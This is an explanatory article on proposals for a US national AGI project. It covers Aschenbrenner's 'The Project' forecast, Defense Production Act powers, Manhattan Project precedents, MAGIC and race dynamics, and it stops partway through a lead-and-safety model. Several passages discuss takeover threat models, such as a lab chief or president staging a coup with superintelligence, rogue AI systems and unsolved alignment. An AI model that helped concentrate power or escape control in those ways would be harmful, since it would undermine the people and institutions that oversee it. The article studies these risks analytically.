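# Proposals for a Government-Led American AGI Project

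## What a national AGI project is, and the ideas the proposals rest on

A national AGI project is a state-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The state may own the work, buy it under contract or run it jointly with companies.

Two texts brought the idea to Washington in 2024. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people, posted an essay that Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) put at 165 pages. One chapter, Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, forecast that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like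 program" to acquire AGI. The commission advises Congress on what trade with China means for national security.

People arguing over both texts keep asking whether such a project would protect America's survival or everyone's, and whether a head start over a rival makes anyone safer.

### The vocabulary

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) defines AGI as AI that reaches at least human level in every cognitive domain, and reserves "superintelligence" for AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task. The commission's definition of AGI combines the two, describing AI that is as good as people or better in all cognitive domains and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A program could meet the first half of that definition and still be some way short of the second, so it matters which half Congress would be funding.

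Levin and Maas give two reasons why the distance may be short. First, a machine with human-level understanding would still have a computer's speed and memory. Even one that read English only at a high-school level could memorize everything on Wikipedia. Second, it could do AI research. If AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones again, progress might accelerate sharply, in what is called an intelligence explosion.

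Most arguments for a national project rely on that possibility, because it would turn small differences in timing into large differences in power. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in AI capability. A six-month lead ordinarily means somewhat better products, but during an intelligence explosion it might mean being several generations of systems ahead. It might even bring a decisive military advantage, which is enough superiority to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. A developer could also use the six months to go more slowly and check its work. Its safety margin is the part of its lead that it can use this way without letting the rival pass.

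Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model takes an enormous computing cluster, but the resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing their weights without help from their own government. Aschenbrenner considers this problem almost enough to justify a government project by itself.

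### How far state control can go

A government can direct AI development without owning any of it. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) lists forms of government control roughly in order of intrusion, from regulation to outright ownership. Regulation can require companies to report their large training runs, admit inspectors, or get a license before they start training. Contracts are more intrusive, and range from a single purchase to a standing partnership that builds models only for the military. Next, the government might share in management by appointing directors, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, or by setting up a joint committee modeled on the War Industries Board of the First World War. It might also compel the leading companies to pool their researchers and computers in one venture.

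Cheng and Katzke expect Washington to take ownership only as a last resort. When they wrote, the industry had drawn more than $1 trillion in private funding, and Nvidia, its main chip supplier, had a market value of $3 trillion. A takeover would also remove the competition that many officials credit for the American lead. More importantly, the government could probably get what it wanted by less drastic means. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum. It focuses on who holds a model, who may release it, and who has the final say when company and state disagree. On that view, a company could stay legally private while officials made every important decision. Aschenbrenner forecasts an arrangement of this kind, which the common term "nationalization" describes poorly. He compares it to the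 Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

The most often cited legal tool is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when national defense calls for it. The legal publication Lawfare compares this to the government jumping the queue for an AI company's services. Title I also covers the allocation of scarce materials, services and facilities. To ration a material across the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

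The president might create a national project without any change of ownership by using the two powers together. In Hastings-Woodhouse's sketch, the president would order AI companies to accept government contracts, then direct the supply of computing power so that nobody outside the project could train a leading model. A literal reading of the Act seems to permit this. Whether it would work in practice is disputed, especially if Congress or the courts did not support it.

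The Act does not let a president seize a company. The 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. So far, the government has not used the Act for anything close to a national AGI project. The Biden administration invoked it in 2023 to make AI developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to override the AI company Anthropic's limits on military use, as Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week, according to Lawfare.

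Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a House bill to extend them would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. The government was still awarding money under the Act three weeks later, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). But the Act's fund pays for incentives under a separate title, so the awards don't show whether the power to compel is still in force.

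### The Manhattan Project

Later writers borrow freely from the history of the American atomic bomb, and they borrow different parts of it.

The Manhattan Project started slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee. According to Aschenbrenner, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 in research money, and Szilard believed that slow officials delayed the project by at least a year. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, but the American committee ignored their report for months. The full-scale effort began in December of that year.

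The Army took over in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The government owned the plants that enriched uranium and produced plutonium, but companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide operated them under contract, so even the classic state project relied partly on private business. The project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

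The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or $24 billion in 2023 dollars according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Levin and Maas put its peak annual spending at about 0.4% of US economic output, which would have been about $80 billion in 2020. Another wartime military research program, the B-29 bomber, cost more.

Fear of a German bomb had motivated the scientists from the start. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from building one, but the work at Los Alamos continued.

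At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) cite this figure in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* to argue that a big project can keep a secret. Most of the workers and most of Congress did not know what the project was making. Harry Truman became vice president in January 1945 but got a full account only after he became president in April, although Henry Wallace, the previous vice president, had known about the project since 1941.

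Soviet intelligence knew much more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American colleague, each passed it details of the plutonium bomb before the war ended. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Even with the plans, Soviet engineers had needed four years, much of it spent building reactors and making plutonium. By contrast, a thief who copied an AI model's weights would need only enough computers to run them.

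### Securitization

People tolerate a lot once they accept that survival is at stake. In 2001, road crashes killed about 42,000 people in the United States, and the attacks of 11 September killed nearly 3,000. Drivers carried on much as before, but air passengers accepted searches and watch lists because their government presented terrorism as a threat to the nation and most of them agreed.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of international relations call it securitization when someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The threat may be real. These scholars are interested in the process because many real dangers are never securitized, and because securitizing an issue changes what a government can do.

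A referent object is the thing whose survival is said to be threatened, usually a nation. Presenting a danger as a threat to something larger than a state, such as humanity, is called macrosecuritization, as in the campaigns over the ozone layer and nuclear winter. The choice of referent object tends to suggest a remedy. If the danger is that China gets superintelligence first, the obvious answer is to move faster than China. But American speed adds to the danger if the threat is superintelligence itself, and restraint or a joint effort starts to look sensible. The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that great powers often fail to deal with threats to everyone because they usually choose the nation as the referent object.

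### Earlier ideas of a single project

The idea of a single large AGI project predates 2024, and the people who first wrote about it mostly had goals other than winning a race.

Levin and Maas wanted a way to tell when an AGI project would become possible, but did not call for one. Their argument depends on what they call surface area, meaning how far a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. They think that if the United States had spent 40% of its output on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 the sub-problems were clear, and more money could speed up the work. AGI might reach the same point, which they call the runway, when the main theoretical breakthroughs have been made and the rest is engineering.

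Levin and Maas worried about how governments would react on noticing that enough money could produce AGI. Until that is possible, a state gives up little by cooperating. Once it is possible, each state may reason that if it can sprint, so can the other side. It may then start at once, even if it is unsure that the runway is real and even if neither side wants AGI for conquest. In their haste, states would then neglect safety. Levin and Maas also feared that an authoritarian state might sprint in secret and win, so their paper already contains both referent objects. They proposed watching for warning signs, such as a known relation between resources and performance, or laboratories suddenly finding uses for far larger budgets.

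One of their markers is out of date. They assumed the private sector could not afford a Manhattan-scale effort, but four years later Cheng and Katzke put private money in the trillions. A state that launched a project now would contribute more through its authority than its money, because it can compel rivals to merge and bring in the intelligence services to guard the result.

In May 2023, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called for a national AGI project to make AI development safer. The leading AI companies would have to join a public-private venture under a civilian agency, possibly the Department of Energy. They would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and work together on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Low-risk work would continue as before, but the riskiest training runs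 could take place only in secure government data centers cut off from outside networks. Hammond also wanted testbeds where academics could study large models, and computing facilities for the government's own use.

Hammond argued that the government should pay for models more powerful than any company could profitably build, including ones it had reason to think dangerous, to learn what they could do years before the market produced them. He conceded that training such a model might itself set off a runaway superintelligence, but he preferred to find out under controlled conditions rather than slow down. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, he wrote, then either everyone is dead anyway or the project turns up solid grounds for shutting itself down. This argument holds only if somebody else would have built such a system regardless, which Hammond believed because he considered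 a worldwide crackdown on AI research implausible. If he was wrong about that, his project could cause the kind of accident it was set up to study.

MAGIC, a consortium of states that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in October 2023, would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else's training runs above a set amount of computing power and have cloud providers enforce the limit. Researchers would work inside a single guarded facility, where they would first try to build provably safe systems no more capable than existing ones. They would move on to stronger systems only if that worked, and otherwise stop and wait. All members would share the benefits.

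Here the referent object is plainly humanity, and a lead doesn't matter because no competitors are left. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model, so the limit would have to fall too, and that concentrating safety research in one place might slow it down. They chose not to address the plan's largest gap, which is whether governments would ever agree to the ban. Without the ban, MAGIC would be another competitor that moves slowly by design.

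## Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government takeover, June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he published *Situational Awareness*, the essay that contains the forecast. He grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025). At Columbia he co-founded a chapter of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement influential in AI safety. In 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed that November along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it.

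OpenAI hired Aschenbrenner in 2023 for its safety team, called superalignment. He co-wrote the team's paper "Weak to Strong Generalization", according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), a profile for investors. The paper addresses the problem that people may be unable to check the work of a machine that understands more than they do. The researchers simulated this by having a weak model train a much stronger one, and the stronger model usually outperformed the weak one.

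OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported that the company had accused him of leaking information. He gave his side that June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released with the essay. He said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers, and that such sharing was normal at the company. He believed the real reason for his firing was a 2023 memo in which he warned that OpenAI could not stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights. He had sent the memo to board members after a security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning. He also said OpenAI held against him a conversation in which he predicted to someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project.

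OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner's security complaints led to his departure. A spokeswoman said in a statement printed by The Blaze that the company had dealt with the incident before he joined, but he says it happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo. Either they mean different incidents or one of them is wrong. The dispute matters because much of his case against private labs rests on what he says he saw at OpenAI.

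When he published the essay, Aschenbrenner launched an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, with money from the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and other technology investors. It bet on companies that would profit from the AI build-out. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, put the fund's capital at $45 billion before July 2026, when AI stocks fell, its lenders demanded more collateral and it lost 67% in a month. It sold most of its public holdings to the hedge fund Citadel. The SEC then subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading, according to Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, though such an inquiry does not necessarily mean anyone did anything wrong. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* gives a lower peak of more than $20 billion and puts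 the fund at over $10 billion in November 2026, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

Aschenbrenner's fund gives him a financial interest in the subject, though its losses have little bearing on whether the government will take over AI. He gains if spending on AI grows as he predicts, and any merger of the leading labs would directly affect the fund's stake in Anthropic. Goldman reports that many safety researchers felt he had turned their warnings into a pitch to investors. A former OpenAI governance researcher said that some people who worry about AI's dangers think he sold out. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, sees the fund as a way for Aschenbrenner to get people to listen to ideas he sincerely holds.

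### From shock to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on his experience of the pandemic. In late February 2020 he could see that Covid cases were growing exponentially, yet almost nobody in authority was acting. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. He expects Washington to treat AI the same way, ignoring the danger while it is visible only in trend data, then responding late and clumsily, but on an enormous scale.

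*The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, forecasts that the first big shocks will come in 2025 or 2026, when AI beats people with PhDs at solving problems and earns the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents trained on clusters costing over $100 billion will begin to automate software engineering and other office work. The chapter also expects a frightening demonstration at some point, such as a model helping a novice make a bioweapon or hacking critical systems on its own. The discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American labs might add to the alarm.

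These events matter mainly for their effect on opinion. Aschenbrenner thinks scientists, executives and officials will come to agree that AGI is close, as physicists came to agree about the bomb when experimental results accumulated. In his forecast, the mood in Washington is somber by 2026 or 2027, and people in the Pentagon and Congress are asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leading labs then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), which he compares to the safety commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and The Project is running by 2028 at the latest. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030.

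The step from technology to politics is the doubtful one, because AI could advance on schedule without officials reaching Aschenbrenner's conclusion. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions, most of the technological predictions it examined were on course by May 2026, but the labs had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. The pandemic is also a better precedent for the size of a government's response than for its form, because Washington spent vast sums in 2020 but left the vaccine companies in private hands.

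### Why he thinks companies cannot do it

Aschenbrenner says that he would almost never recommend heavy government involvement in an industry, and that he applied this rule to AI until he worked at a lab. He now thinks startups are good at turning research into products but unfit to handle superintelligence, and he gives four reasons.

One reason Aschenbrenner expects a government takeover is espionage. He argues that if China can copy the weights of an American superintelligence, American precautions are worthless, because everyone's safety will then depend on the precautions China takes. He doubts that any company could stop Chinese intelligence once stealing the weights became its top priority. Researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring. They would work in the sealed rooms that governments use for secret material and have less freedom to leave their jobs. The data centers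 would need physical protection.

Some evidence suggests that the labs were careless. In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a staff forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its AI, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the hacker apparently had no link to a foreign government and that OpenAI did not tell the FBI. An intelligence service, with a state's resources, could presumably get further.

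Patel doubted that nationalizing the work would make it secure. Aschenbrenner replied that only the government has experience protecting such things. It does have more experience than any startup, but it failed to keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos. Even if he is right about security, it doesn't follow that a merger is needed. The threat of theft is a strong argument for government protection, but intelligence agencies could provide that while companies went on running the labs, which is roughly what Patel preferred.

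He also worries that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without the staff's help, because AI would have replaced most of them. He thinks the labs' own safeguards are worthless, and he has in mind OpenAI, where the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and Altman returned within days. By contrast, he argues, American courts, laws and military traditions have restrained a government that could already kill almost every civilian in the country. He calls this preference for long-lasting institutions over new ones Burkean, after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke.

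Patel objected that a president in charge of superintelligence could stage a coup too. He thought several competing companies might keep one another in check, and warned that nationalizing AI would be hard to undo. Aschenbrenner answered that there would be at most two or three companies, in a frantic race. He added that giving more people their own nuclear arsenals does not keep nuclear weapons under control.

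Patel's objection is stronger than Aschenbrenner allowed. Constitutional limits work partly because presidents need other people to carry out their orders, and generals can refuse illegal ones. If AI can replace a lab's staff, it can eventually replace soldiers too, and that check disappears. Aschenbrenner proposes training the AI systems to follow the Constitution, but this assumes somebody has already solved alignment, which is one of the tasks he wants The Project for. He also suggests having the Senate confirm the project's leaders and Congress control its budget. Those checks would be most useful early on, while the project still depended on people and money.

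Aschenbrenner argued that commercial pressure might push competing labs to rush through the intelligence explosion, and that at least one would probably cut corners on safety. He told Patel that OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to superalignment research, used the promise to recruit people, and then broken it. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team within weeks of dismissing him. He also argued that labs might want to use part of their lead to work more carefully, but could do so only if they acted together.

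Aschenbrenner thinks regulation is too slow to fix the problem. He imagines officials in the middle of an intelligence explosion, with ambiguous test results and some signs that the next system might go wrong. They are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He compares making such decisions to fighting a war, and wants a chain of command that is used to making them.

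A chain of command can force a decision, but it can't make the test results any clearer. Nor would a merger remove the foreign competitor that makes delay so damaging in his example. It could stop American labs from racing one another, which is a real advantage. Whether that justifies a takeover depends on how fast AI advances. Patel was willing to consider one if AI went from human level to superintelligence in about a year, but otherwise wanted to wait for evidence. Aschenbrenner partly agreed. He said he did not expect the government to nationalize anything until the situation was clear, and that the labs' voluntary safety policies were useful for noticing when it was. He also admits in Situational Awareness that he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

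Aschenbrenner's last reason is the state of the world during and after the intelligence explosion. He wants the government to pool Western talent and chips, beat the authoritarian powers and defend the data centers against sabotage or attack. It would then have to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to make new weapons, and shut down any rogue systems from other countries' projects. He speaks of serving all of humanity, but usually describes the stakes as the survival of the United States and of liberal democracy.

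Some of these are jobs for a state, since no company can enforce a treaty or shoot down a missile. Whether a merged project would win the race is less certain. Patel said the labs have different teams, software and habits, and that combining them might slow everyone down. Aschenbrenner cited Google's merger of its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, which he called a little messy but fine. Patel replied that both belonged to the same company and merged at a much earlier stage.

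They also disagreed about money. Aschenbrenner expected a trillion-dollar training cluster by 2030 that would use over 20% of American electricity production. He conceded that private investors could perhaps pay for it, but thought building it quickly would require government involvement.

Patel asked why America should give the most important technology in history to a top-down government if it wants to beat China in order to prevent top-down control of the world. Aschenbrenner answered that he saw no alternative. He accepted that less government involvement might have been enough if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival, so his case for state control depends heavily on the existence of such a rival.

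### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner does not insist on government ownership. The project might be a joint venture of labs, cloud providers and the government, which he likens to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He notes that this would give private companies a far larger role than they have in the nuclear field, where they may make parts for a bomb but never possess a finished one. Patel cited Operation Warp Speed as a success led by the private sector. In that 2020 program, the government promised to buy Covid vaccines in advance and companies developed them. Aschenbrenner replied that The Project would look more like that.

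The comparison to Warp Speed understates how much control the government would take. The vaccine companies competed with one another, kept their staff in place and sold their vaccines. The Project would merge the participating companies, move their best researchers to a guarded site and reserve military uses for the state. Ownership would stay private, but the companies would lose control over what they built and who could use it. Aschenbrenner said of the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret aircraft division, that the military makes the decisions.

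Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish once the danger has passed. Boeing made bombers for the Air Force and then used what it learned to build the 707 airliner, and nuclear power followed the bomb. Companies outside The Project could meanwhile release models about two years behind the best. Patel thought this got the timing wrong. Nuclear power arrived about a decade after the bomb, whereas superintelligence would make almost everything possible at once. Companies inside The Project would by then have robot factories and decades of new science, and might need nothing that the rest of society could sell them. Aschenbrenner conceded that distributing the gains would be rough and that he did not know how it would work.

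Other countries would join in two tiers. The model for the inner tier is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Aschenbrenner would include Britain because DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their role in chipmaking, and other NATO allies for their industry. These partners would add resources and act as a check on American power.

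The outer tier is modeled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, and on the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could include non-democratic countries. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with members of this tier and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, accept limits on technology with military uses, and make safety commitments.

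Both precedents worked less well than he suggests. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and no longer needed help, and a country with superintelligence would need its partners even less. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most countries stayed out of the nuclear arms race, but they could check for cheating by looking for reactors and enrichment plants. A stolen copy of a model would be much easier to hide than those facilities, though the computers needed to run it at scale would not be.

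### Forecast or recommendation

Aschenbrenner writes twice in Situational Awareness that his main claim is descriptive, a prediction that the government will take charge whatever anyone thinks of it. Yet he also calls The Project the only sane option, titles a section "Why The Project is the only way" and argues that if it is going to happen, it should happen early. He told Patel that he had very mixed feelings about it and would rather use superintelligence to cure diseases.

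Aschenbrenner can consistently predict a government takeover of AI and recommend it, but the two claims need different evidence. The forecast needs evidence about how officials behave, what the law allows and what governments did with similar technologies, while the recommendation needs a comparison of the likely results with those of other arrangements. His four reasons are almost entirely about what would be better. They support the forecast only if officials will see things as he does, which he mostly takes for granted.

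The best evidence for the forecast came from Patel, who had asked policy people in Washington about nationalization. They told him that it was rare and legally difficult, but when he asked about superintelligence in particular, they guessed that the government would nationalize it. Aschenbrenner called this a short summary of his view. But these were a few informal answers to a question that assumed superintelligence already existed. It is quite plausible that Washington would step in if a lab built one tomorrow. The forecast he put dates on is bolder, because in it the government merges the labs and moves the researchers at least two years before superintelligence arrives.

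Calling The Project inevitable also shifts the debate from whether it is a good idea to when it will start, which allies will join and whether it will be competent. Aschenbrenner says these are the questions that remain, and he dismisses almost all other AI politics as a sideshow. Some critics say that predictions like his help cause the race they describe.

### Objections to inevitability

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts nearly all of Aschenbrenner's premises, including that investment will soar, that it will produce AGI and that armies will depend on the result. He denies that a government takeover follows, because the same argument could have been made about electricity. Every tank and missile, and every factory that makes them, needs electricity, but there was never a Manhattan Project for it. Steel, explosives and computing are just as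 important to military power, and for most of them the government is a customer, often not the largest one.

Governments control most weapons by keeping only the last few steps of production secret. A B-2 bomber needs jet engines and a lot of electricity, but a rival who has both cannot build one without the blueprints and the right engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual, Tabarrok argues, because the state controls so much of the supply chain. The question is then whether AGI is more like a nuclear bomb, which is a weapon as soon as it exists, or like a new industrial capacity, which becomes a weapon only when combined with other things.

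Tabarrok finds support for the industrial comparison in Aschenbrenner's own essay. Aschenbrenner stresses that models need "unhobbling", meaning the tools and extra training that let them use abilities they already have. He reports that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, but 14% to 23% inside Devin, a system that let it work as an agent. If a model's performance depends so much on what people add to it, the military could buy the model on the open market and keep its additions secret.

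Some readers replied that the model needs more protection than the additions, because a few engineers can build the additions in months, whereas training the model may take a $100 billion cluster. A rival who stole the weights would avoid the expense of training and could build the additions at home. On this view, the weights are like enriched uranium, the one ingredient that is hard to get, and electricity never had an equivalent. The reply is convincing as long as training stays that expensive and the additions stay cheap, but it supports guarding the weights more than merging the companies that make them. Tabarrok's comparison to electricity gets weaker as models need less help to do useful work, since a model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack on its own is closer to a finished weapon than to a power supply.

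The forecast could also fail because the government acts too late. Aschenbrenner's sequence depends on AI alarming officials before it can improve itself. If the first system that alarms them can already do AI research, other developers might be only a year behind, with enough chips and expertise to catch up, and seizing one lab would not stop them.

Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, also criticized the forecast in *Soft Nationalization*, published two months after the essay. They agree with Aschenbrenner that national security will lead the government to intervene, and they don't expect Washington to slow AI development without an international agreement that includes China. But they consider a single Manhattan-style project one of the less likely outcomes. They expect officials to choose from thirteen groups of policy tools as problems arise, and to stop when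 they have enough control.

They illustrate this with three hypothetical crises. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions, and Washington limits where those researchers can work and travel. In 2029, after learning that China has built swarms of autonomous drones, the government demands security clearances, puts its own people on the labs' boards and requires permits for advanced chips. In 2035, a biotech startup finds that its AI can design viruses to kill chosen ethnic groups, and the government buys the company outright and bans similar private research. Even in this most drastic case, the government takes ownership of only one firm and uses bans, licenses and permits to control related work elsewhere.

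This piecemeal approach is legally easier than nationalization, which would need Congress's approval. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the president can tighten export controls without Congress, and can use emergency economic powers to stop a company from moving money or model weights abroad.

The disagreement is partly about words. Cheng and Katzke treat The Project as total nationalization, but Aschenbrenner said it need not be, and a joint venture run through defense contracts would fit easily on their list of softer measures. Their term "soft nationalization" covers everything from routine inspections to a government buyout, so almost any future policy could fit it, which makes their prediction hard to prove wrong.

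Cheng and Katzke do disagree with Aschenbrenner about speed and about whether the labs will merge. They expect government control to tighten gradually, often through several measures at once, and think the government is unlikely to consolidate the labs. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030 and a crisis that changes weekly. If he is right about the pace, there will be no time to work through policy options, and the government may take whatever control it can get immediately. If progress is slower, officials can probably get most of what they want without a merger and would have little reason to attempt one.

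## The argument that a longer lead makes superintelligence safer

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of Situational Awareness before his forecast of The Project, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should race toward superintelligence so that it has enough of a lead to slow down before superintelligence arrives. He thinks the same lead would protect America and make an AI disaster less likely.

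His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage over every country without it.
2. Building it safely may require slowing down at critical moments.
3. Rivals cannot rely on a treaty to slow down together, because either of them could break it and win.
4. In a close race, neither will slow down alone.
5. So only a country with a long lead can afford to be careful, and that country should be the United States, together with its democratic allies.

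Aschenbrenner suggests that the leading country might have to delay by roughly six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure it can trust its systems. A country with a two-month lead would then be four months behind, so he says such a lead leaves no margin. A country with a two-year lead would still be a year and a half ahead. It could also use its lead without pausing, by moving a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research.

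He doesn't derive these figures from anything, and the six-month figure matters most. A two-year lead would also be too short if alignment turned out to need five years of extra work, while almost any lead would be enough if it needed only two weeks.

### How much a few months could be worth

Aschenbrenner's evidence for the first premise is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could produce a century of military progress in under a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the coalition's advantage.

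Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find nearly all of its weapons, since one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could manage even this. Better sensors would locate the submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. But the drones and factories would take time to build, and the rival could use that time to catch up or attack.

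He also considers a faster route, in which the first superintelligent systems disable an enemy's forces by hacking them, before any factory exists. A lead of a few months might then be decisive. This is the most speculative version of the premise and the one that makes a close race most frightening, because a side that was even slightly behind could be defeated.

### Why he expects treaties to fail

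A treaty could give everyone time to be careful without anyone needing a lead, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a treaty fanciful. He argues that by the time Washington and Beijing fear superintelligence, they will also see that falling months behind could be permanent. Both would be tempted to start a secret crash program, which arms-control specialists call breakout, and each would suspect the other of doing so.

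Aschenbrenner explains the problem by comparing two kinds of nuclear disarmament. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals in the 1980s, they kept thousands of weapons each. Cheating would have gained either of them little, because a few hundred extra warheads could not have protected it from retaliation. If both had agreed to go to zero, a cheater with ten bombs would have been the only one with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a ban on superintelligence would resemble an agreement to go to zero. He also argues that disarmament is especially fragile while technology is changing fast, and gives the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example.

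The temptation to break out of a ban depends on how long breakout takes and how soon others would notice. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that governments could verify a ban. They think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, and that its energy use, supply chains and staff would reveal it. Aschenbrenner's own forecast supports this, since he expects the largest training cluster to need 100 gigawatts of power, which would be extremely hard to hide. If breakout took a year and the other side detected it within a month, that side would have eleven months to respond, so cheating would not be worth the risk.

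This reply gets weaker with time. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a cheater needs, and a country that already had AI able to do research might break a ban using data centers it had built for other purposes. So a ban would be easiest to verify years before anyone could build superintelligence, which is when governments are least interested in a ban. Aschenbrenner may be right to reject a treaty signed in the middle of an intelligence explosion, but he gives much less reason to reject one signed earlier. Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

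### A model of leads and safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between winning and being careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

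Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

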